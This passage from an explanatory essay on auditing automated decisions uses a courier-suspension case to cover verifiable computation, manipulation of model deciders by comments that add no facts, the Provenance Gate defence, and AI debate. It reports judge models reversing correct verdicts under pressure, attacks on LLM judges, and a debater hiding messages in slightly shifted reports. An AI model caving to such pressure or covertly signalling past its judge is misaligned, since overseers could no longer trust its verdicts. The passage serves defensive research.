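After 20 rounds, only one step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The parties agree on the memory before this step and disagree on the memory after it, so the referee runs the step herself and sees who is wrong. She doesn't need a copy of the memory to do this. If the parties build their fingerprints as a *Merkle tree*, which hashes values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single fingerprint, they can reveal one value out of a billion and confirm it with about 30 hashes.

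An honest party's fingerprints always match the true computation, so a dishonest opponent must eventually defend one false step. This works only if at least one party is honest. If the platform and the auditor report the same false score, they have no dispute and the referee computes nothing. Xia and colleagues note another disadvantage: an outsider cannot verify the result alone, as she could with a zero-knowledge proof. The courier cannot be the second party unless the platform lets her run its model. A regulator could fill that role, as could an expert who works for the courier under a duty of secrecy. The referee must also set deadlines, because a party about to lose would otherwise have an incentive to stop answering.

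Honest parties can disagree too. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In the standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run large models may add numbers in an order that varies between runs or between types of chip. Even the smallest rounding difference changes the whole fingerprint. The search would then end at a step where nobody had cheated, and the referee would blame whichever party's chip rounded differently from hers.

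Engineers can solve this by forcing every machine to perform the operations in the same order. Or the referee can accept small differences, but a dishonest platform can exploit the tolerance. If she ignores differences of up to 0.005, the platform can report 0.801 for a courier who scored 0.799.

Language models add deliberate randomness when they choose words. Both parties can reproduce it if they use the same *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. But a platform that picks the seed itself could keep trying until it got the outcome it wanted. It should therefore commit to a seed first and combine it with a random number that somebody else supplies afterwards. (Kroll and colleagues' article includes fair random choices among the tools for procedural regularity.)

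### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed rule gives the announced outcome for the committed inputs, but the rule may be terrible. If the Australian government had provided a commitment and a proof for every Robodebt demand, it could have shown that it averaged all recipients' incomes by the same formula, but the debts would have been just as wrong.

The inputs may also be false. If the platform has mixed up two accounts, it can commit to a stranger's trace and produce a valid proof that the trace warrants suspension. The courier can spot this mistake if the platform shows her the trace, but she cannot easily spot a false entry that looks plausible, and no calculation on the committed data will expose it. Brandes proposes checking for false records by comparing them with records that the decider did not write, such as the restaurant's log of when she collected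 the meal. Recording who supplied each input helps with this and also defends against manipulation.

A proof also doesn't establish that anyone had the authority to adopt the rule. Denmark's tax authority, then called SKAT, used to pay some refunds of dividend tax on the basis of spreadsheets from certain Danish banks. The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) notes that Danish public law turned out not to permit this scheme, because it effectively delegated SKAT's decisions. Proof that SKAT had paid exactly the sums in the spreadsheets would not have been a defence.

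Proofs cover only the decisions the platform has logged. If a manager suspends couriers by hand without logging it, every proof in the log will still pass. Numbered receipts for each decision would make gaps easier to notice, but somebody would still have to look for them.

The abstract of a talk on Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* proposes proving the technical properties that can be proved, and providing the evidence that political, legal and social oversight needs for the rest. The project does not claim to settle these remaining matters with cryptography.

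### A tax authority that could not show what it relied on

SKAT's other main refund scheme led to the dispute in the Commercial Court. Danish companies paid 27% of each dividend to SKAT as tax, and some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, could claim it back. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015, SKAT paid just under 12.1 billion Danish kroner (about £1.4 billion) on 4,170 invalid claims that arose from elaborate share trading around dividend dates. SKAT sued the people behind the claims, but to win it had to prove that particular false statements in them had misled it into paying.

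Claimants sent in a form and a credit advice, a financial firm's document reporting a payment relating to a dividend. One clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90% of the scheme's claims, and by 2015 he was handling about 70 to 80 a day. He checked that the figures were consistent and that the claimant had the right tax status in a country with a suitable treaty. Mr Justice Andrew Baker found that Nielsen had not relied on any statement about who owned the shares, because considering such things was not part of his job. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, calls the system "largely automated". The judgment describes a person doing clerical work, though his checks were mechanical enough for software to perform.

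SKAT also argued *systemic reliance*. As Dechert explains, English law recognises that a computer system can rely on information that no human considers, if its designers built it on the basis that whoever supplied the information was making a true statement. The judge accepted that such a case could be sound in principle, but SKAT presented no evidence about how its refund scheme was designed. It did not call the senior officials who, in his view, must have been able to explain the design, and he counted this against SKAT.

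The evidence that did emerge suggested that SKAT had not relied on the statements it claimed to have relied on. In 2006 and 2007, its officials had examined a claim for more than 405 million kroner and recognised that the usual documents did not show the trading behind a claim, which they needed to know about to assess it. SKAT later simplified the form and dropped a requirement that the Danish company certify the tax deduction. The Commercial Court described SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". The disputed claims on Carlsberg's 2015 dividend alone equalled 75% of all the tax on it. The judge thought a process that looked for entitlement could not have produced such results. He concluded that SKAT had known it was not receiving the statements and had paid anyway.

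Better records would probably not have won this case, since they would have confirmed that nobody checked entitlement. But they might have prevented some of the losses. If SKAT had been required to write down what must be true for a refund to be due, and which document established it, the gap would have been hard to miss. A cryptographic proof would have confirmed only that each payment followed the procedure, since the documents were there and the figures were consistent.

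According to Dechert, SKAT obtained permission to appeal the judgment in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027. A UK Supreme Court decision in SKAT's favour on 1 July 2026 concerned a different claim, as Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court narrows issue estoppel doctrine in Skatteforvaltningen v MCML ruling* (2026) reports. The decision allowed SKAT to pursue the broker MCML over 286 disputed tax vouchers and did not decide whether Solo Capital's claims had misled SKAT.

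## Telling legitimate persuasion from manipulation

A platform can prove that it applied its announced rule to the material on file, but that material often includes text from people who want a particular outcome. When the courier appeals, the file may contain her own account, a complaint from the customer and a comment from a rival courier. Whoever reads the file should change the decision if a new fact warrants it, but not because somebody claimed to be an expert or described the same facts more cleverly. Judging arguments by how convincing they are will not separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation, since manipulators also try to be convincing.

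### A test based on the source of the change

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, define a change of decision as legitimate if and only if one can attribute it to an authorised change of fact. They call any other change *manipulation*, regardless of the quality of the argument. A fact is authorised if it comes from a source that the procedure allows to supply or correct facts, such as a designated reviewer. To apply the definition, a platform needs *provenance*, a record of who supplied each piece of input and with what authority.

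Suppose the platform accepts the restaurant's order log as an authorised source. The platform can legitimately end the courier's suspension because the log shows that she collected the meal, but if it ends the suspension because three friends wrote to call it an outrage, it has been manipulated, even if she is innocent.

Wang and colleagues argue that a comment with no new facts cannot change the right answer. Their reasoning goes as follows.

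1. The question put to the decider fixes the rule, including any threshold.
2. The correct decision depends only on the rule and the facts of the case.
3. An unauthorised comment that states no new fact leaves both the rule and the facts as they were.
4. The correct decision is therefore the same before and after the comment.
5. If the decider was right before the comment and then changes its answer, the new answer is wrong.

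The argument relies on *invariance*, a principle of rational choice that requires the same decision however one describes the problem. People often violate it. Patients may react differently to an operation with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate, although both figures describe the same operation. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The fifth step lets researchers count manipulated decisions as errors without assessing each new answer on its merits.

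The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that the rule and the facts determine a single right answer. If the platform's terms forbid "suspicious movement" without defining it, a comment that proposes a sensible reading may be a fair contribution to an open question. Second, the fifth step requires the decider to have been right at the start. If it was wrong, a comment can correct it without any new fact by pointing out something it overlooked in the record, as lawyers often do. The definition would still class that correction as manipulation, because it depends only on where the change came from. The definition is therefore a better guide to when software may change an outcome by itself than to which arguments should be considered.

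### Cheap talk

Wang and colleagues also draw on game theory. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed *cheap talk*, which consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify. A rational receiver ignores such messages when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge enough.

If couriers can add the sentence "I would never cheat" to an appeal, both honest couriers and cheats will add it, since doing so takes no effort. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it is not evidence either way. Talk can be informative when the courier's and the platform's interests mostly coincide. For example, a courier has no reason to lie to the platform about which entrance a restaurant uses. A verifiable message, such as a photograph with a timestamp that the platform can check, can inform even a suspicious receiver.

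This is a good reason to ignore bare assurances but a weaker reason to ignore arguments about the record. The theory assumes a rational receiver who has already drawn every conclusion the record supports. A tired reviewer or a fallible model has not, so either might learn something from an argument and could check it against the record.

### How often decision models gave way

A *typed decision model* reads a case and returns only a probability, one of several options, or a score. Because it produces no free text, other software can act on its answer directly, and hidden instructions in the input have little effect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such instructions steered Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, to the attacker's intended answer in only 1.8% of decisions.

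Wang and colleagues tested whether Jev would also resist comments that contained no instructions or new facts. They used 300 questions from three public collections and attacked 216 that Jev answered correctly. The attacker could add up to ten short comments, each labelled as external, and could not alter the record or the question. A separate model rejected any comment that stated a new fact. The researchers counted a reversal only if the answer moved clearly past the boundary of the correct one.

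| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Reversed | Reversals confirmed by an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 91 | 20 | 16 |
| Choices based on a long story | 67 | 44 | 40 |
| Scores for the sentiment of a film review | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| All | 216 | 75 | 65 |

The comments reversed 34.7% of the correct decisions, or 30.1% counting only the reversals that a second model confirmed as free of new facts and other violations. Repeating the question without comments changed only 1.4% of answers, and 72 of the 75 reversals recurred in all five further trials, so chance does not explain the result. On questions that both Jev and the model being compared had answered correctly, the comments reversed 47 to 67% of answers from five other models and 15 to 31% of Jev's.

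Checking for new facts can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. JevOut, a rival to Wang and colleagues' attack, succeeded on 125 of 221 questions, but 99 of those successes added new facts about the case, so the changed answers may have been right. Only 24 passed the independent check. Two human annotators also reviewed 30 successes from each attack and agreed that there was a new fact in 17 of JevOut's and in none of Wang and colleagues'.

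An ordinary appellant would probably do less damage than the attacker behind the 34.7% figure. The attacker knew the correct answer, saw the model's probabilities, and could query it up to 100 times per question, though a success took only about 14 queries on average. A courier usually gets one appeal. A fixed comment, not tailored to the question, reversed 17.1% of decisions, nearly all of them in the long stories. But the attacking model was small, and with a stronger one, the share of confirmed reversals on a subset of 59 questions rose from 34% to 58%.

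The models were most vulnerable when asked for an overall judgement on a long story. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend explicit thresholds and definitions, which leave less room for interpretation. "Did the trace show a speed above 300 kilometres an hour outside a mapped tunnel?" is harder to argue with than "Was the movement suspicious?", though it may be a worse test of fraud.

### Deciding again without the outsiders' text

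Wang and colleagues' defence, the *Provenance Gate*, checks whether the model would reach the same decision without the comments. It does not try to detect which comments are manipulative.

1. The platform labels every new entry in the file with its source.
2. The model decides the case on the original record, and again with all the new entries included.
3. The gate removes the unauthorised entries, and the model decides on what remains. If there are no authorised entries either, this is just the original decision, so the gate needs no extra query.
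4. In the same query, the model says whether any authorised entry changes the rule instead of the facts. If the decision has changed and the model gives less than a 50% probability to "no", a human reviewer takes over. A reviewer also takes over if the answer lies exactly on the boundary between two outcomes.
5. Otherwise, the decision from the third step stands. If the unauthorised entries alone would have produced a different one, the gate holds that change and reports it.

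In the examples below, the original decision was to uphold the courier's suspension. The restaurant's log is authorised, and the comments are not.

| New entries | Decision with all entries | Decision without unauthorised entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant's log, which clears her | Lift | Lift | Lifted |
| Angry comments from her friends | Lift | Uphold | Upheld, and the change held |
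| The restaurant's log and a rival's hostile comment | Uphold | Lift | Lifted |
| Her own true statement that she was in an underpass | Lift | Uphold | Upheld, and the change held |

The third row shows why the gate cannot just compare the decisions before and after the new entries. Both decisions upheld the suspension, so comparing them would not reveal that the rival's comment had cancelled the effect of a legitimate correction.

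The result depends on the original decision, the decision without unauthorised entries, and the model's answer about changes to the rule. The model produces all three without seeing any unauthorised text, so nothing an outsider writes can change the result, even if they know exactly how the gate works.

The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which Jev does only approximately, and that the platform labels every entry correctly. If an attacker slips unlabelled text into the record or takes over an authorised account, the gate treats the attacker's text as trusted. The proof also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the model gets the case wrong on the authorised material, the gate returns the wrong answer.

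In Wang and colleagues' tests, the gate stopped all 75 successful attacks on Jev, holding 74 changes and sending one case to a reviewer. It also stopped all 225 on the other five models. Four defences that rely on the prompt, for example by warning the model about the comments or marking them, stopped between 41% and 57% of the attacks on Jev. When the researchers reran the attack against each of these defences, so that it could adapt, the defences reduced its successes by only 24 to 38%. (Testing with attacks that adapt to the defence is a method in its own right.)

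The gate's perfect score is less informative than it looks, because these attacks included no authorised entries. The gate therefore returned the original decision, which the researchers had selected for being correct. They did not run an adaptive attack against the gate, because the proof rules out success through the comments, but a real attacker would more likely target the labels.

A more demanding test is whether the gate lets legitimate corrections through. The researchers wrote 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact, and 42 unauthorised variants. With the gate, Jev accepted every authorised change and followed none of the unauthorised variants, compared with 11.9% without it. The smallest model wrongly held back or referred 45.5% of the authorised changes, so a weak model creates a lot of work for reviewers. Eighteen invented records are too few to show how the gate would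 perform on real appeals.

### What the gate costs an honest outsider

The second and fourth rows of the table have the same result, although the friends' comments are worthless and the courier's statement is true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate holds a change even when it results from an outsider pointing out a real error. They suggest sending such comments to an authorised reviewer, who can confirm the fact and add it to the file.

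The harm therefore depends on how quickly someone does this. In the Seattle study of deactivated drivers, the median wait for reinstatement was 11 weeks. If cases stopped by the gate waited that long, the platform's original mistake would stand for 11 weeks. The platform could let the courier work while she waits, but then any cheat could also keep working by sending in a plausible story.

The gate also gives considerable power to whoever lists the authorised sources. If a platform authorised only its own staff, every successful argument by a courier would count as manipulation until an employee adopted it. Couriers should be able to challenge the list, and the platform should include sources it does not control, such as restaurants' logs.

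Some decisions cannot be made without reading text from outsiders. A marker has to read an essay to grade it, and a court has to consider the appellant's arguments to decide an appeal. Because such text is written to influence the decider, the decider has to consider it while resisting any part that is mere pressure.

### Challenging a judge after the verdict

A *judge* here is a person or model that decides between competing submissions. Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers. Such a judge can look reliable because it gives the same verdict each time it reads the same submissions, but an appeal also presents it with an objection.

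Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had two older judge models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each choose the better answer in 100 pairs. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and neutrally asking the judges to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged the verdicts in three ways: by expressing doubt, by reporting that outside experts disagreed, and by giving reasons in favour of one answer. The answers stayed the same throughout.

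When the challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. Appeals to authority changed 74% of verdicts. Where the researchers knew which answer people preferred, 64% of the changes were away from that answer.

These judges reversed 54% of their incorrect verdicts but also 45% of their correct ones, which makes them less useful in appeals than judges that changed their minds only when they were wrong. The likelihood ratio of a reversal is about 0.54/0.45 = 1.2, so a reversal is almost no evidence that the first verdict was wrong. Since about 68% of the first verdicts were correct, most reversals overturned correct verdicts. The judges' confidence ratings didn't help identify the errors either, because they were at least 70 out of 100 in every case.

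Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the challenge named an answer regardless of the verdict, so it sometimes supported what the judge had already decided. These challenges changed 19.4% of verdicts, or 31.7% when they included appeals to authority. About as many verdicts moved away from the named answer as towards it, so the judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to which answer the challenger wanted.

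The two results are not fully consistent. If opposing challenges overturn 49% of verdicts, a test in which about half the challenges are opposing should overturn at least 24%. The exact rates probably depend on the set-up. For an appeals procedure, the 49% figure seems more relevant, because the losing party always argues against the verdict. Neither version had an opposing advocate to defend the original verdict.

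The order and number of challenges also mattered. In one sequence, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after a later appeal to authority, and 18.6% after a final challenge with reasons. Someone who could stop at any point would stop when the verdict suited her, so a platform that uses a model to hear appeals should fix the number of rounds in advance. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the model to identify a substantive error before it changes a verdict. They had not tested this, and a model that changes its verdict under pressure may also invent an error to justify the change.

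### Other defences for AI judges

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works in detail, selected from 863 on language models as judges. Many of the attacks it describes use hidden instructions or odd strings of characters instead of arguments, but the judge must still assess the submission without obeying it. No defence in the survey solves this problem.

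| Defence | Result in the studies reviewed |
|---|---|
| Any single defence, in a test of five models | Attackers evaded it 32 to 67% of the time |
| A committee of seven different models | Attacks still succeeded 10 to 19% of the time |
| Three methods of detecting planted text | Missed 40 to 100% of attacks |
| Breaking up the input text differently before the judge reads it | Among the most effective, but makes ordinary judgements worse |
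| A language model that screens submissions | Among the most effective, but expensive to run |

The figures come from separate studies with different models and attacks, so they are not a ranking of the defences. The committee has the best result of the defences with a success rate, but each extra member is likely to add less protection than the last, because judges that share a weakness can be fooled by the same attack. In the same study, attacks designed for one open model worked on another 50 to 63% of the time.

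Some ways to make a judge more robust take little effort. The survey reports that judges that compare two submissions are harder to fool than judges that score each one separately. It also reports that the wording of the judge's instructions alone can change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a platform should test several versions before picking one.

The scoring guide also needs protection. In one study, researchers made small edits to a judge's guide that barely changed the judge's results on standard tests but reduced its accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%. Independent evaluators rated the edited guides better than the originals. Such an edit changes a rule rather than a fact, and the Provenance Gate would catch it only if someone put the edit in the case file and the model recognised it. The platform could instead commit to its guide in advance, as with its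 fraud rule, and have a second person test every revision on cases the editor has not seen.

### Gaming the inputs

An outsider can add text to a file or change the facts that the decider measures, and job applicants do both. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied self-promotional text that adds no qualifications to a résumé but improves its ranking. The tactic works best when few applicants use it and all are about equally good. It stops working when it becomes widespread, presumably because rankings are relative and the gains cancel out. When applicants differ in quality, it has less effect on average but occasionally lifts a weaker applicant above a stronger one.

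An applicant who acquires a genuine but useless certificate presents a different problem, because everything in the file is true. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, and starts to admit pupils on that basis. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming*. It breaks no rule and involves no lie, but it gives an unintended advantage.

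Checking provenance does not prevent gaming, because the number of books has actually changed and the school can verify it. The same is true of the Uber drivers who went offline together to push up fares. If the company's rule is that fares depend on how many drivers are online, the rise in fares results from an authorised change of fact and is not manipulation under Wang and colleagues' definition. If fares are supposed to reflect a real shortage of drivers, the number online is only a proxy for that shortage, and the drivers have gamed it.

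Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-move game. The decider publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then sees the rule and changes her features only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The decider wants decisions that are correct for people's original features, so it should anticipate these changes when choosing its rule.

Suppose a platform gives its best-paid orders to couriers with high reliability scores, and that couriers who score 61 or more really are reliable. Qualifying for these orders is worth £100 to a courier. She can raise her score by taking lots of short, easy orders, which costs her £10 a point in lost earnings and makes her no more reliable. To qualify, she will raise her score by up to nine points, but not by ten. Suppose also that there are ten couriers at each whole score from 41 to 80, so 200 of the 400 are reliable.

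| Score required | Unreliable couriers accepted | Reliable couriers refused | Average cost for a reliable courier to reach the required score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 90 | 0 | £0 |
| 65 | 50 | 0 | £5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | £22.50 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | £52.50 |

If the platform requires 61, everyone who starts at 52 or above gets in. If it requires 70, a courier who starts at 60 needs ten points and doesn't bother, while one who starts at 61 needs nine and pays £90, so the platform makes no mistakes. At 75, it starts to lose reliable couriers.

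The platform needs to know how hard it is for couriers to change their scores, which is modeled as a cost function. For a broad class of cost functions, called *separable*, Hardt and colleagues show how to efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule for separable costs is always a threshold. For cost functions in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were only roughly correct.

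### Who pays for a higher threshold

At a required score of 70, the platform's decisions are perfect because reliable couriers have spent £4,500 on pointless orders. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average in the last column the *social burden*, which is how much meeting the requirement is expected to cost someone who deserves to be accepted. They assume that moving further up the scale of predicted success costs more and that moving down costs nothing. Under these assumptions, they prove that making decisions more accurate than they would be under the rule that is best without gaming also raises the social burden.

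The decider can still choose how much accuracy to aim for. In the example, any requirement between 61 and 70 is a reasonable compromise. Raising it from 70 to 75 helps nobody, because the platform loses reliable couriers and those who start between 61 and 74 spend more or drop out. Milli and colleagues imagine an aid organisation after a natural disaster. The people who most need help would find a stricter test very hard to meet, but false claims use up money that could have gone to them, so the best threshold is probably in the middle. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually if people are likely to learn how to game it only over time.

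The burden can fall more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose some couriers ride bicycles and need £20 to gain a point instead of £10. With a requirement of 70, the average cost for a reliable cyclist to reach it is £45 instead of £22.50. Cyclists will pay for no more than four points, so those who start between 61 and 65 drop out, although they are as reliable as the motorcyclists who get in. Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups differ only in that one's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, raising the requirement never shrinks the gap in burden between them.

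A gap in burden also arises if deserving members of one group tend to have lower scores to begin with. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When they simulated higher thresholds, the gap in burden grew. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so the study does not measure the actual burden on black borrowers.

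### Secrecy and real improvement

A decision-maker might prefer to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues do not consider this a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They allow that some rules may work well only if kept secret. Most later research has assumed that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) instead considers decision-makers who withhold the rule, and notes that people will still try to influence the outcome. Secrecy may then reduce successful gaming, but it may not stop people from wasting effort on wrong guesses, and it makes honest challenges harder.

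Another approach is to reward changes that are real improvements. The model in Hardt and colleagues' paper treats every change as gaming, but a student who studies harder for an entrance exam may also become a better student. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) is part of a line of research in which people's efforts can change their real qualifications as well as their measured ones. If the short orders in the example had taught couriers to be reliable, some of the £4,500 would in effect have paid for training, and the platform would have had less reason to keep out those who started below 61.

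*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) concludes that a decision-maker can stay accurate after people adapt if it relies on features that cause the outcome. These features remain connected to the outcome when people change them, while features that merely accompany it lose their value as predictors. A decision-maker that relies on causes also rewards what helps people succeed.

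The distinction matters for the advice a platform gives suspended couriers. If it tells them to turn on high-accuracy positioning, those who comply will send better traces, which are easier for the model to assess. If the platform says that the model counts sudden jumps against them, some will install an app that smooths the trace, and the platform will lose a warning sign without learning anything about where they were. Deciding which features are causes can be hard, though, and dropping the others may make the model less accurate as long as no one is gaming it.

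## Opposing advocates before a judge

When Dutta and Moharir challenged their judge models' verdicts, nobody defended those verdicts. Courts usually hear both sides, in the hope that each party will expose the other's mistakes and omissions. Economists have worked out some conditions under which this hope is justified, and AI researchers have begun to test it with language models as advocates. How well the approach works depends largely on what the parties know, whether the judge can check it, and how well the judge compares arguments.

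### When interested parties reveal what they know

Suppose the reviewer in the courier's case wants to know how accurate the fraud detector is at the underpass. She considers accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% equally likely. The platform has measured the accuracy and wants her to think it is high. It may show her the figure or say nothing, but it can't invent one, because she can check its records.

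If the platform never showed its figure, she would estimate 70%, the average. So a platform with a figure of 80 or 90% would do better to show it. Once she realises this, she will take silence as a sign that the figure is 70% or less, and the same reasoning applies again.

| Figures at which the platform says nothing | Her estimate if it says nothing | Figures it would do better to show |
|---|---|---|
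| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 70% | 80 and 90% |
| 50, 60, 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 50, 60% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | None |

A judge who treats a party's silence as the worst case will learn the figure the party holds, whatever it is. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed such situations in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). For the result to hold, the judge must know that the party has the information and which way it wants to push her, and she must be able to verify whatever it shows.

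A less sceptical reviewer might assume 70% whenever the platform said nothing, so a platform with a figure of 50 or 60% would hide it. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can make up for the reviewer's lack of scepticism. If the courier also has the figure, the courier will reveal it when it is 50 or 60%, the platform will reveal it when it is 80 or 90%, and at 70% the reviewer's guess is already right. This works only if every wrong decision leaves at least one party who would prefer the right one and can prove that it is right. The courier would usually prefer the right decision but cannot prove that it is right, since only the platform has the measurements. Giving the courier an advocate does not help much if the advocate cannot see the logs.

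Silence is also harder to interpret if a party may have nothing to show. If there is only a 50% chance that the platform ever measured the detector's accuracy, the reviewer's estimate after silence settles at about 66%. A platform with a figure of 50 or 60% then gains by hiding it, because the reviewer can't tell that platform from one that never measured. If the chance is 90%, her estimate after silence is about 57%, and only a platform with a figure of 50% gains by hiding it.

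Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) uses this effect to compare an arbitrator who relies on reports from two opposed parties, who can withhold evidence but not fake it, with one who investigates by herself. Shin found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, because she can hold silence against whichever party was more likely to have evidence. When she investigates by herself and finds nothing, she can't infer whether somebody is hiding something. This is another reason, besides the platform's better access to the evidence, to make it produce other couriers' traces from the same spot, and to count it against the platform if it doesn't.

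Both results take the evidence as given, but somebody has to look for it. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) why organisations don't pay one neutral person to investigate both sides. Suppose searches for evidence of fraud and for evidence of innocence each succeed 60% of the time, independently of each other. The platform keeps a temporary restriction on the account unless the evidence points only one way. It pays an investigator £100 if the case ends in permanent suspension or full reinstatement.

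If she searches on one side only, she expects £60. If she searches on both, she gets paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so she expects £48. The second search therefore lowers her expected pay, even if it costs her nothing. If the platform instead hires two advocates and pays each £100 only when the result favours his side, each expects £24 from searching and nothing from staying idle, given that the other searches. Both will therefore search if it costs each of them less than £24.

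The argument assumes that pay can depend only on the decision. If the platform can judge the quality of an investigation directly, it needs advocates less. Advocates also have a reason to hide whatever hurts their side, so the procedure still relies on the opponent to find it.

### AI debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes *debate* as a way for a person to supervise AI systems whose work she couldn't check alone. Two AI systems, each trained to win, argue opposite answers before a judge. The proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

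A debate can narrow a large question to a small one, as refereed computation does. Suppose one debater claims that 300 of 1,024 honest couriers' traces jump at the underpass, and the other claims 200. The first must split its total, say into 160 for the first half of the list and 140 for the second. Its opponent must dispute one of these numbers, because if both were right, the total would be right too. After ten such rounds, the judge has only one trace to check. Debaters can also do this with ordinary arguments, by dividing a claim into the smaller claims that support it.

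Irving and colleagues measured the benefit with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge can take only a *polynomial* number of steps, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one adviser, she can verify answers in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. The full tree of possible moves is far too large for the judge to examine, but two perfect debaters need to show her only one line of play.

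Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, which supports a false claim with, say, 100 plausible steps. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but can't work out which. If only one step is wrong and the honest debater challenges one at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the flawed step. The judge then sees a detailed argument and an opponent who can't point to a mistake in it.

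In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the task so that a *prover* still breaks its claim into steps, but the *estimator* only has to say how probable each one is. The prover must then pick an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that step. The estimator can rate each of the 100 steps 99% likely. If the steps are independent and the claim needs all of them, the whole argument then has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show which estimate is wrong either.

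*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarises the result as showing that an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, these require that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The argument above does not meet this requirement, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the total from 37% to 90%. An honest prover therefore needs a less fragile argument, which may not exist for some true claims.

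### True statements and a hidden purpose

Holland and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the judge reaches the right verdict. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and it also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true facts show that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater picks those that hint at poor maintenance. Its statements are accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge may leave with an opinion on maintenance that nobody has debated. (This resembles manipulation without new facts, except that the decision itself does not change.)

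Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of the problem. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and its opponent can challenge any report. Both estimate these probabilities from random samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater with a hidden message can therefore shift every report slightly up or down, depending on the message. Holland and colleagues prove that a small enough shift barely affects its chance of winning. The amount the transcript can reveal about the message grows with the number of rounds multiplied by the square of the shift, so a debater that halves the shift to be safe needs about four times as many rounds to reveal as much.

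A partial remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average error over recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average while a steady shift remains, so a check over 100 rounds can detect a steady shift about a tenth as large as the smallest that a single-round check would catch. This check requires more work from the judge.

The proofs concern information in a transcript, and the researchers did not test whether human judges form false beliefs from it. The proofs do show that a debater rewarded for correct verdicts still has some freedom in how it argues. For the courier, this would matter if a reviewer lifted her suspension but kept a vague impression that she was careless, which then affected the next complaint about her.

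### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 human judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

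| What the judges experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

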